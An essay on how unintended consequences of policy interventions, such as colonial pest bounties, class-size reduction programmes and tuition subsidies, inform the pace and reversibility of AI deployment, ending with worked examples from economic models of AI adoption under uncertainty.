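# Lessons from the Unintended Consequences of Large Economic and Social Interventions for AI Deployment

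## What is an unintended consequence, and why compare AI with policy reforms?

An unintended consequence is an effect of a deliberate action that the people acting did not aim for. The idea has a long history. John Locke wrote to a member of Parliament about the side effects of regulating interest rates, and Adam Smith argued that merchants pursuing their own interest often serve other people without meaning to. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its modern form in 1936 with "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a paper on why people who act with a clear purpose so often get a different result.

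Governments face this problem on the largest scale because they can change the rules for millions of people at once. An intervention is a deliberate change, by a government or a company, to the conditions under which many people live or work. Its side effects may be welcome. For example, the fortified zone between the two Koreas keeps people out and has become a large wildlife habitat. Others are drawbacks that accompany the intended benefit, as when an irrigation scheme brings farmers water but also spreads schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease that people catch from infested water. Side effects can also be perverse, meaning the reverse of what the planners wanted. Years of irrigation, for instance, can leave so much salt in the soil that yields fall. "Unintended" is broader than Merton's "unanticipated" because it includes harms that planners foresaw but did not want, such as illness caused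 by a canal whose engineer knew about the parasites.

Merton listed five causes of unintended consequences. The most obvious is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on a decision. The French officials who built modern sewers in colonial Hanoi did not anticipate rats, which lived there without predators just as ships and trains were bringing in plague, according to the historian Michael Vann in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). Another cause is error, when people have the facts but reason badly from them, or repeat what worked last time. Australia imported cane toads to control pests in its sugar-cane fields, but the toads did not control the pests and became pests themselves.

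Immediate interest leads to unintended consequences when people focus on a pressing goal and overlook later harm. The United States funded Afghan guerrillas against the Soviet Union, and the ruin of the country helped the Taliban to rise. Basic values can have the same effect, because people who feel bound to act may not consider what follows. Many supporters of American Prohibition in the 1920s saw it as a moral cause, but it drove small alcohol suppliers out of business and left the trade to organised crime. Merton's remaining cause is the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that does not come true because people change their behaviour in response to it. A health ministry's warning of an epidemic may frighten enough people into vaccination to prevent the outbreak, which can make the warning seem exaggerated.

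Merton drew no general moral against planning from all this. In his view no blanket statement, for or against, was warranted.

### Trying, watching and undoing

The tools for catching side effects early are mostly simple, and a bicycle helmet law can illustrate them. In 1990 the Australian state of Victoria made helmets compulsory for all cyclists. Head injuries fell, but so did the number of young people cycling, apparently because they thought helmets were unfashionable. Fewer cyclists means fewer injuries whether or not helmets work.

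A cautious government could begin such a law with a pilot, for example by requiring bicycle helmets in one town for a year before deciding on wider use. Or it could choose a staged rollout, introducing the law district by district with time between districts to look at results. Neither is much use without monitoring, which means regularly collecting information about what is happening and reading it. If a ministry counts only head injuries, the law will look like a success even if fewer people are cycling, so the ministry must plan beforehand to count cyclists too. Even then, the number of cyclists might have dropped for some other reason, such as a wet summer or a new bus line. Evaluators therefore want a comparison group of similar people or places that the law does not yet cover, so they can estimate what would have happened without it.

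Reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can undo an intervention and its effects, and how much money and effort that takes. A parliament can repeal a helmet law quickly, but a teenager who gave up cycling because of it may never start again. The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and the first signal that decision-makers could have used. The longer the lag, the more teenagers give up cycling and the harder the harm is to undo. A stopping rule can save time after the signal arrives. Ministers agree in advance that a particular result, such as a one-fifth fall in the number of young cyclists, will halt or reverse the rollout without further debate.

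All of these tools have gaps. For instance, a pilot in one town cannot show equilibrium effects, which are changes in prices, wages, staffing or behaviour across a whole market that appear only when an intervention is large.

### AI deployment as a large intervention

AI deployment means making an AI system available for real use, as distinct from training or testing it. When a company releases a chatbot, or changes the model behind one, that single decision changes conditions for a very large number of people, who then adapt. Students write essays differently, teachers set different essays, and employers rethink what a well-written application letter shows about an applicant. Reactions like these can add up to an emergent effect, which arises from many people or organisations reacting to one another and so cannot be seen in any one of them alone. Welfare reform works in much the same way,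 because the ministry sets the terms and the public decides how to respond. The comparison has limits, including that a company can act without a vote, but it is close enough to learn from.

Older fields are also worth looking at for a practical reason, which is that ordinary risk assessment is hard to apply to many AI risks. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé point out in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that such assessment needs an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For many AI risks, nobody has a reliable estimate because the historical record is thin, the models keep changing, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. A government that waits for conclusive data may get it too late.

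AI already reaches enough people for its unintended consequences to matter. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, and a third of individuals used generative AI in 2025. Use falls steeply with age. In the European Union, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI tools in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). European Central Bank economists, who survey about 20,000 people in 11 countries each month, estimate that the share of euro-area workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office but is yet to* (2026).

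The most frequent measurements come from the United States, where the Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods and services, and that about 10% had by late 2025. The bureau then widened its question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the bureau's data kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. Firms slightly underestimated how much they would use AI. In surveys up to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

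The reliability of such figures depends on who answers and what they are asked. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI, a far higher share, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

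The wording of the American question has also changed twice within a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau began asking firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Willison noticed the change while trying to update an old chart, which also shows that early signals can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management had used the bureau's data to suggest that large companies were losing interest in AI. Among firms with 250 or more employees, use on the broader question then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

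Firms report few effects from AI on themselves so far. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported no impact on employment or productivity over three years. Tabarrok notes that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. These results are only partly reassuring, because surveys of individual firms are good at measuring effects within each firm but poor at detecting effects that emerge between firms.

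Learning from older interventions requires asking the same questions about each one: what first signaled that something was going wrong, how long that signal took to arrive, whether anyone could act on it, and whether they did.

### Hirschman's objection

A collection of policy side effects invites suspicion because opponents of reform have long used such effects as arguments. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture that was an early version of his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that these opponents have made the same three claims since the French Revolution. They say a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), change nothing that matters (futility), or endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). They have favoured the perversity argument. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the pursuit of liberty in France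 would end in oligarchy, and the American writer Charles Murray claimed in 1984 that welfare programmes had produced more poor people.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but thought them much rarer than the talk about them suggests. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but probably not so many that deaths go up. Unemployment benefits may tempt some people to stay unemployed, but hardly anyone will blind himself to qualify for a disability pension. Side effects usually cancel only part of the gain. Hirschman also argued that the idea of unintended consequences originally brought uncertainty into social thought, and that people who always expect a reform to achieve the opposite of its aim remove that uncertainty by claiming to know the result.

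Trying to prevent a feared side effect can also cause harm. Critics of the English Poor Laws insisted that relief encouraged idleness, and in 1834 Parliament responded by making the workhouse the only form of assistance and keeping it deliberately harsh. By 1837 Disraeli was campaigning against the new law. Demonstrations and riots followed, and officials in the north of England never fully applied the law.

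The objection still has merit. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a reassessment of Hirschman's argument, concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three theses, but that they are often "evidence-free speculations" and that the left uses them as well as the right. In debates about AI, anyone can use them to warn that releasing a system will backfire, or that a rule against releasing it will.

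Hirschman's complaint reflects a sampling problem. Spectacular failures get names and textbook chapters, while a harm that an official catches early may leave only a memo, or no record at all. Welcome side effects attract little notice because they pose no urgent problem, and policies with hardly any side effects attract none. Hirschman had found an example of this distortion in his own research on Colombia. Most accounts there held that a 1936 land reform, Law 200, had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. After reviewing the historical record, he concluded that the law had achieved a good deal of what was promised.

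A list of failures alone cannot show whether a precaution works. Suppose that nine out of ten famous policy disasters had no pilot. If nine out of ten successful policies had no pilot either, the figure is no evidence that pilots help. It is more useful to compare practices in the failures with those in interventions that somebody corrected in time: what people measured, how soon they looked, and who had the power to stop the intervention. This is only a partial remedy, since corrected cases are also known only if someone recorded them.

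Hirschman himself gave a reason to expect such cases. He argued that where policy-making is repetitive and incremental, people apply past experience to new decisions and have a good chance of noticing and correcting a perverse tendency. His argument depends on that condition, because a change that comes all at once offers no earlier round to learn from.

### The cobras and the rats

The best-known story about unintended consequences has little historical evidence behind it, as The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) pointed out. In the story, British officials in colonial Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named this the "cobra effect" in 2001, and people use the story to argue that governments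 should intervene only when they must.

Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and government files for evidence that people had bred snakes to collect rewards. The records discussed in its *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* mainly concern Madras and Bombay. Madras began paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872, spent £15,728 within a year, and in May 1873 halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper correspondent mentioned an allegation that people were breeding the snakes, but doubted it in the same sentence. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding them", but cited no instance of it. Asked in 1887, the Bombay Natural History Society called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". Sir Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite, wrote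 in 1891 that breeding would never pay because venomous snakes take too long to grow.

The society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. But it has its own reasons for wanting to discredit the story, and missing records do not prove that nobody ever raised a cobra for money. The naturalists themselves conceded that villagers who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Still, the tale of mass breeding and release is probably false. Bombay's reasoning also shows how a belief like this survives, because officials who hold the reward down for fear of breeders cannot tell from the absence of breeders whether the fear was justified.

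There is a documented case of the same kind from Hanoi. In 1902 the French authorities there, afraid of plague, paid Vietnamese rat catchers for each rat, and asked for only the tails to keep the carcasses out of city hall. The daily totals, which Vann found in a French colonial archive, began at 500 rats and at one point passed 20,000. Vann told Gilbert that after about three months, officials discovered rats without tails outside the city. They then found farms where villagers raised rats for the bounty, and a black market that supplied tails from all over northern Vietnam.

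The first signal in Hanoi was a live rat with no tail, which no clerk was assigned to count. It took at most three months or so to reach the health authorities, who ran the bounty and could change its terms once they knew. Until then, their own statistics were misleading, because the city counted exactly what it paid for, and more cheating made the campaign look better. Madras had relied on the same sort of figure thirty years earlier. Its monthly count of dead snakes rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, but officials could not have told from that figure whether there were fewer snakes.

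## Why do some effects appear only at full scale?

A pilot changes conditions for a small group but leaves their surroundings mostly the same, whereas a full programme changes both. The full programme may use up the supply of something it needs, move prices or wages across a market, be handed to a different organisation, or give people a reason to work around its rules. So even an honest, well-run pilot can predict the wrong result. School class sizes are an unusually well-documented example, because one American state ran a large experiment and other states then acted on it.

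### The Tennessee experiment

Project STAR (Student Teacher Achievement Ratio) began in 1985 as a compromise between Tennessee legislators who wanted smaller classes across the state and colleagues who thought them too expensive. In 79 schools, researchers randomly assigned entering kindergartners and their teachers to a small class of 13 to 17 pupils, a regular class of 22 to 25, or a regular class with a full-time aide. The classes kept those sizes for four years. Von Hippel and Wagner report in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?* that small classes raised reading and mathematics scores by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations, while the aides made no difference. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

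The result is strong because chance, rather than ambitious parents, decided who got a small class. But Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, notes that only schools with at least three classes per grade could take part, and that 37% of the pupils were black, compared with 21% of children in the state. Black pupils gained most from small classes, so a representative sample would probably have shown a slightly lower average gain. Teachers also knew that a good result might bring them smaller classes permanently. The economist Caroline Hoxby suggested that this inflated the gain. She found no effect of class size in Connecticut schools where class sizes rose and fell with the local population and no teacher was taking part in an experiment.

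For anyone planning a statewide programme, though, the main limit of STAR was that it held the supply of qualified teachers and spare rooms constant. Tennessee had enough of both for the small classes in those 79 schools.

### Running out of teachers

In July 1996, six weeks before most schools reopened, California's governor signed a law that paid schools $650 for each pupil from kindergarten to third grade in a class of 20 or fewer. Classes had averaged about 30. By the end of that school year, 88% of first-graders were in small classes.

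The official evaluation, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), found that the number of teachers in the affected grades rose by 46% in three years, from 62,226 to 91,112, partly because enrolment was growing. The share of teachers without full credentials rose from 1.8% before the reform to 12.5% in its second year. Schools turned libraries, computer labs and assembly stages into classrooms.

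To measure how this affected learning, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, compared grades and years within the same school, which excluded the effects of schoolwide changes. Having ten fewer pupils in a class raised average scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher, rather than one with at least two years' experience, lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07. An earlier report, *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement in California* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2002), shows the same trade-off in the share of third-graders who scored above the national median in mathematics. Having ten fewer pupils in a class raised that share by about 4 in every hundred, and having a new teacher lowered it by about 3, so children who got both gained little or nothing.

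In the second year of the programme, about 12% of teachers in grades two to four were in their first year, so most children did not have a new teacher. When Jepsen and Rivkin simulated the short-run effect on the whole state, smaller classes raised mathematics scores by 0.126 standard deviations, and changes in teacher experience and certification reduced that gain by only 0.010. Even in poor schools with mostly black and Hispanic pupils, these changes reduced a gain of 0.114 by only 0.015. Von Hippel and Wagner cite this study for the claim that new teachers cancelled the benefit of smaller classes, which is roughly true for the classes they taught but not for the state as a whole. The simulation may still understate the damage, because experience and certification explain only a small part of the differences in how well people teach.

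The shortage of teachers cannot be the main reason why California gained so much less than Tennessee. Jepsen and Rivkin's estimate for California already excludes the effect of inexperienced teachers, and it is still much smaller than the gain in Tennessee's STAR experiment. They reported their results in standard deviations of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores. Chingos estimates that their mathematics result equals 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations of pupils' scores, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 in STAR.

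California's apparent failure of scale was probably due in part to a weaker intervention. Its small classes had 20 pupils, not far below Tennessee's regular classes of 22 to 25. An influential 1978 review had found large gains when classes fell below 20, but few Californian schools could afford to go lower. Tennessee's pilot, STAR, may also have overestimated the benefit. A Minnesota study of ordinary variation in class size estimated the benefit of ten fewer pupils at 0.04 to 0.05, about the same as in California.

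The first usable signal in California came from staffing records, because the state had no statewide examination until the programme's second year and so had no earlier scores to compare with. By then the credential figures were alarming, and officials could act on them. They raised the payment per pupil to $800 that year, increased the grants for new classrooms, and later offered bonuses to teachers who took jobs in low-performing schools, but they did not slow the expansion. The share of first-year teachers fell nearly to its old level within a few years, but in 2001 more than a quarter of black pupils in high-poverty schools still had a teacher without full certification.

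### How good is the statewide evidence?

Florida reduced class sizes more gradually. In 2002 its voters narrowly approved constitutional limits of 18 pupils per class up to third grade, 22 in grades four to eight and 25 in high school. The limits applied to district averages at first, to school averages from 2006, and to each class only from 2010. In *The impact of a universal class-size reduction policy*, Chingos (2012) compared places that had to shrink their classes with places that already complied, and found little if any effect on achievement. According to von Hippel and Wagner, inexperienced teachers do not seem to explain this result.

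Defenders of small classes object that the evidence from both states is much weaker than the experiment's. Jeremy Finn, a co-author of one of the first papers on STAR, reviewed the Florida study for the National Education Policy Center in 2010. He pointed out that the groups it compared differed in class size by only about half a pupil to three pupils. The districts in both groups also received similar extra money. So the district comparison tested whether forcing districts to spend that money on smaller classes worked better than letting them choose how to spend it, not whether small classes help.

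Chingos also compared individual schools, where funding was not equal and class sizes differed by as much as three to four pupils. He again found no gain in test scores, though he found some signs of better attendance in elementary schools and less crime and violence in middle schools. But this difference in class size was at most half of Tennessee's eight pupils.

The Californian evidence has a different weakness. Almost every school adopted small classes within a few years, so there were hardly any schools without them for comparison, and Bohrnstedt and Stecher called their own results on achievement inconclusive. The economist Diane Schanzenbach criticised Chingos and a co-author for giving too much weight to poor studies. In his reply, Brookings' *Reviewing the Evidence on Class Size*, Chingos accepted that the statewide evaluations had significant limitations, but added that her standard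 would leave no evidence on programmes of that size.

STAR is better evidence than anything from California or Florida on whether a child learns more in a class of 15 than in one of 23, and neither state's results show that small classes fail. But STAR could not show what happens when a state adds nearly 29,000 teachers in three years. The evidence on that comes from counts of teachers and their credentials rather than from test scores. It is fairly certain that scale changed who taught the classes, but much less certain how much that change reduced learning.

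### When prices move

A person's potential wage with a college degree and their potential wage without one both depend on how many other people go to college. The usual evaluation ignores this and treats the difference between the two wages as fixed for each person. One extra graduate has no noticeable effect on wages, but a few hundred thousand lower what employers pay for a degree and raise the pay of workers without degrees, who become scarcer. The benefit of college therefore shrinks as the programme that promotes it grows.

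*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) estimated how much wage changes alter the effect of a tuition subsidy. It used a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s to simulate an extra $500 subsidy, paid for by a tax. College attendance rose by 5.3% in a partial-equilibrium estimate, which holds wages fixed, but by only 0.46% in a general-equilibrium estimate, which allows wages to adjust.

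Both figures come from simulations, not observations of a real economy. The result also assumes that young people foresee the fall in graduate pay and choose not to enrol. When the simulated students ignored future wages, the short-run rise in attendance was much closer to the larger figure. If real students are short-sighted, early enrolment numbers would look like a success, and the fall in graduate pay would appear only when the extra graduates looked for work.

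The model also shows why a comparison group can fail at this scale. A much larger subsidy of $5,000 raised the lifetime earnings of people who would stay out of college either way by about $9,500, in 1995 dollars, because workers like them became scarcer. Higher taxes took slightly more than that, leaving them about $24 worse off. An evaluator who used these people as a comparison group would misjudge what would have happened without the subsidy, because it had changed their wages too.

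AI tools could have effects that appear only at full scale. In a trial, giving a hundred job-seekers a chatbot to polish their cover letters might well help them, but the advantage would disappear once every applicant had one.

### When someone else runs the programme

Tennessee's own attempt to build on STAR failed at an earlier step. In 1989–90 the state began Project Challenge, which gave its 17 poorest districts about $4.7 million, including federal money, to cut classes to 15 pupils in the first four grades. Researchers had organised the classes in STAR, but in Project Challenge the districts had to hire the teachers. The state's education commissioner reported that classes had fallen from between 25 and 28 pupils to 15, and the original evaluators concluded that test scores had risen.

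About thirty years after the programme began, von Hippel and Wagner examined the report cards that the state had published on paper for every district. The cards recorded 24 pupils per teacher in the programme's districts in its second year and 26 in its third, compared with 22 in the other districts. Some kindergarten teachers may have taught two half-day classes, but even if all of them did, the average class would still have had about 20 pupils. The money did reach the districts, where spending rose by about $96 per pupil. The budget could have paid for roughly 216 teachers, enough to come close to the target.

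Von Hippel and Wagner then compared districts just poor enough to qualify with districts that narrowly missed the cutoff. Of 12 comparisons of test scores, only one favoured Project Challenge, by a negligible 0.06 standard deviations. The test had limited statistical power with 17 districts, and the report cards gave no ratios from before the programme, so a small cut in class size remains possible. The case is not evidence that small classes fail to help poor rural children, because those children apparently never had them.

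The signal in this case was a published number. Anyone reading the report cards in the early 1990s, while the state was still paying for the programme, could have compared the ratio of 24 with the target of 15, but apparently nobody did.

A trial in Kenya tested whether the effect of a contract teacher programme depends on who runs it. Such programmes hire extra teachers on short-term contracts to reduce class sizes and give the teachers a stronger incentive to perform well. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* describes a randomised evaluation in 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011. A charity ran the programme in some schools and the government ran it in others. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues found that the programme raised test scores when the charity ran it but had no effect when the government did. They attribute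 the difference to practical constraints on the government and to political forces triggered by the programme's expansion. A bigger pilot run only by the charity would not have revealed this.

### When people adapt to the rule

In the first year, California paid a school $13,000 for a class of 20 but nothing for a class that averaged 21. A school with 30 first-graders and 30 second-graders in two classes could hire two more teachers and have four classes of 15. It could earn the same money by hiring only one teacher and moving ten children from each grade into a combined class, which made three classes of 20.

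The economist David Sims studied the schools that mixed grades in this way and found, as Chingos reports, that the mixing harmed children more than the smaller classes helped them. Sims also found that fourth- and fifth-grade classes, which the programme did not cover, grew by about two pupils. STAR could not have shown either effect, because its schools did not earn money by keeping a class under a limit.

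Two ideas from economics describe this kind of adaptation, and people often confuse them. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 when writing about monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control behaviour. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Hanoi's count of rat tails is a clear case, since the count stopped tracking dead rats once people could sell the tails. In California, a class of 20 had usually meant one teacher with 20 children of about the same age. Once funding depended on class size, a class of 20 more often mixed children of different ages, and officials could learn less about teaching from class size.

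In "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past data partly reflect the policies in force at the time. People base their choices on the rules they expect, so a new policy changes their choices and therefore the relationships. A forecast that assumes the relationships will stay the same is unreliable. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. The relationships can change even when there is no target and nobody cheats. In Heckman's model, for example, the students who skip college because graduates will be plentiful are making a sensible decision under new conditions.

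The remedies differ too. A better-designed measure can reduce a Goodhart problem. Bohrnstedt and Stecher, for example, recommended applying the limit of 20 to a school's average class size rather than to each class, so that a school with 42 third-graders could teach them in two classes of 21 instead of moving some into a mixed class. For the problem Lucas described, better measurement of the old situation is not enough, and a forecaster has to understand how people choose or test the actual rule on people who believe it will last.

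### What a pilot can establish

A well-run pilot can show whether an intervention works for the people who receive it, under the conditions of the trial. A negative result may be the most valuable, because it can save the cost of a national programme. STAR showed that full-time aides did not improve test scores. American schools still increased the number of aides per pupil by 50% between 1992–93 and 2009–10, partly to serve children with disabilities, while the number of teachers per pupil rose by 13%.

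Designers can build some effects of scale into a pilot. The agency that will run the programme can run the trial, and the pilot schools can be funded under the full programme's formula, including its penalty for a twenty-first child. Simple arithmetic can reveal other effects. California could have compared the number of teachers it needed with the number it could recruit. Bohrnstedt and Stecher argue that a survey of school districts before the launch would have exposed some of the problems, and Chingos thinks the state could easily have avoided the damage to teacher quality by raising the payments gradually.

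Changes in prices and wages are the hardest effects to test in advance. To detect them, a pilot would have to cover a whole market, or at least be rolled out in a way that measures effects on people outside the programme. A city may be large enough for a trial of childcare subsidies, since parents rarely travel far for childcare. But graduates look for work across the country, so no local trial of a tuition subsidy can show how a national one would affect their pay.

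## When does it pay to go slowly, and when to deploy in order to learn?

If some effects appear only at full scale, a government that delays a technology also delays the evidence about those effects. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off, and their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate full adoption. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether people can stop using the technology once harm appears and how people discover the harm. In learning by doing, people discover harms only by using the technology at scale, while in lab learning they discover them through tests that don't require wide use.

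### The value of being able to turn back

Suppose a two-part reform is equally likely to gain a country 100 or cost it 120, and nobody can undo it once both parts are in force. Its expected value is −10, so parliament should reject it. Now suppose the first part alone reveals whether the reform will work, and cancelling then costs 30. Starting with the first part has an expected value of +35 (half of 100 minus half of 30), so parliament should begin. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

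Dewatripont and Roland (1995) applied this reasoning to Eastern Europe's transition from communism in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*. In their model, a government chooses the speed and order of reforms without knowing how they will turn out. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start than a "big bang" of simultaneous reforms, and that early reforms should create supporters for later ones.

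Investors can wait too, and a firm that doubts whether a reform will last can put off building a factory until it knows more. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform can make waiting less attractive and so bring more investment. The 1993 version of their paper adds that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse. A reformer would welcome that, but it is a problem for anyone who introduces a risky technology step by step so that they can withdraw it. Each successful step adds to the number of people who would lose if the technology were withdrawn, so it may become harder to withdraw as the rollout proceeds. Economists who model AI adoption mostly treat reversibility as fixed.

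### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for adopting AI slowly. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and they suffer damage that grows with the technology's capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools, for example, may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

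Society learns about the danger just by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to strike in any year, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming at all.

The 2023 working paper of the same title (Acemoglu and Lensman) gives a numerical example. It assumes an initial 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector using the technology gets stuck. A sector that adopts on the first day therefore has a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5).

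In the safest sector, the damage would equal the new technology's output. If that sector got stuck, it would lose everything the old technology would have produced, which is worth 50 years of current output at the paper's discount rate of 4% and growth rate of 2%. The expected loss is 25% of a year's output (0.5% × 50), so the new technology is worth adopting only if it is at least 25% better than the old one. At the start it is no better. After 18 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 9%, which lowers the required advantage to about 11%. A technology that gains 0.6% a year on the old one has just reached that level, and the safest sector adopts it. Adoption then accelerates, and the most dangerous sectors, where damage would be five times output, follow after about 40 years.

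If the new technology gains 1.8% a year instead, adoption starts sooner but takes almost 60 years to complete. Better technology slows adoption because the damage grows with it. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first-year value, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. The long delays therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the damage in a stuck sector continues forever and nobody finds a remedy. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions, which depend on their modelling assumptions.

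They also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology, so waiting reduces output but does not slow learning. They justify this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. In the 2023 version, they concede that early adoption may in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both errors. If that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

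### When knowledge comes only with use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a single planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods, from not at all (0) to everywhere (1). Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner does not know whether the technology is harmful and puts the chance that it is at *µ*. If it is harmful, the chance of noticing this during the first period equals *x*, the level of use in that period, so a planner who does not use AI learns nothing.

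A worked example shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, so a gain in the second period is worth nine-tenths of the same gain in the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 25%, because the expected damage is then less than the benefit.

Take a 20% chance of harm, and suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. Damage from the first period remains, but use can stop. The first period is worth 0.2*x*, since the benefit of 1 exceeds the expected damage of 0.8. The second period can go three ways:

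- The technology is harmless (probability 0.8). The planner uses it everywhere and gains 1.
- It is harmful but nobody has noticed (probability 0.2 × (1 − *x*)). The planner uses it everywhere and loses 3.
- It is harmful and somebody has noticed (probability 0.2*x*). The planner withdraws it and gets 0.

After discounting the second period, the total expected value is 0.18 + 0.74*x*. This increases with *x*, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere at once (*x* = 1), which gives 0.92.

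Now suppose that the planner can expand use but never reduce it. This changes only the last outcome, in which somebody notices the harm but the share *x* is locked in and loses 3*x* in the second period. The total falls by 0.54*x*², to 0.18 + 0.74*x* − 0.54*x*². The best choice is *x* = 0.74 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.69, with a value of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for adopting AI everywhere.

At a 26% chance of harm, AI has an expected loss of 0.04 in any single period. If the planner can withdraw it, full adoption is still the best choice, because the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that information makes the second period worth 0.67. If the planner cannot withdraw it, adopting a share *x* in the first period gives an expected total of −0.036 + 0.662*x* − 0.702*x*² over both periods. The best share is then about 0.47, which gives a total of 0.12. In general, the best partial start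 is *x* = ½ + (*b* − *µd*) ÷ [2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)], where *b* is the benefit of AI, *d* is the damage if it proves harmful, *µ* is the chance of harm and *δ* is the discount factor.

The same calculation for other probabilities gives these shares of full use in the first period:

| Chance of harm | No learning possible | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
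| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0 | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With reversible use, full adoption is worthwhile as long as *b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b* is positive, so *µ* must be below (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*), or 39% in this example. The January 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%. That must be an error, because at a 50% chance of harm full adoption loses 1 in the first period and gains only 0.45 in the second. The draft's formula for the irreversible case has a similar error and would give 0.94 instead of 0.69. With irreversible use, even a partial start is no longer worthwhile when *µ* is above about 29%, but the draft's formula puts this limit at 33%. These errors don't change the direction of Gans's argument, but the wrong limit for reversible use would make the case for rapid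 deployment look much stronger than it is.

Gans examines how the chance to learn changes the incentive to adopt a technology in the first period. He calls a planner optimistic if the technology looks worthwhile even without further learning, and pessimistic otherwise. If people learn by doing and can reverse adoption, learning gives both planners a reason to adopt faster. If they cannot reverse it, learning by doing slows the optimist down and may speed the pessimist up. Lab learning makes no difference to first-period adoption when adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, lab learning slows the optimist down, and the pessimist still waits.

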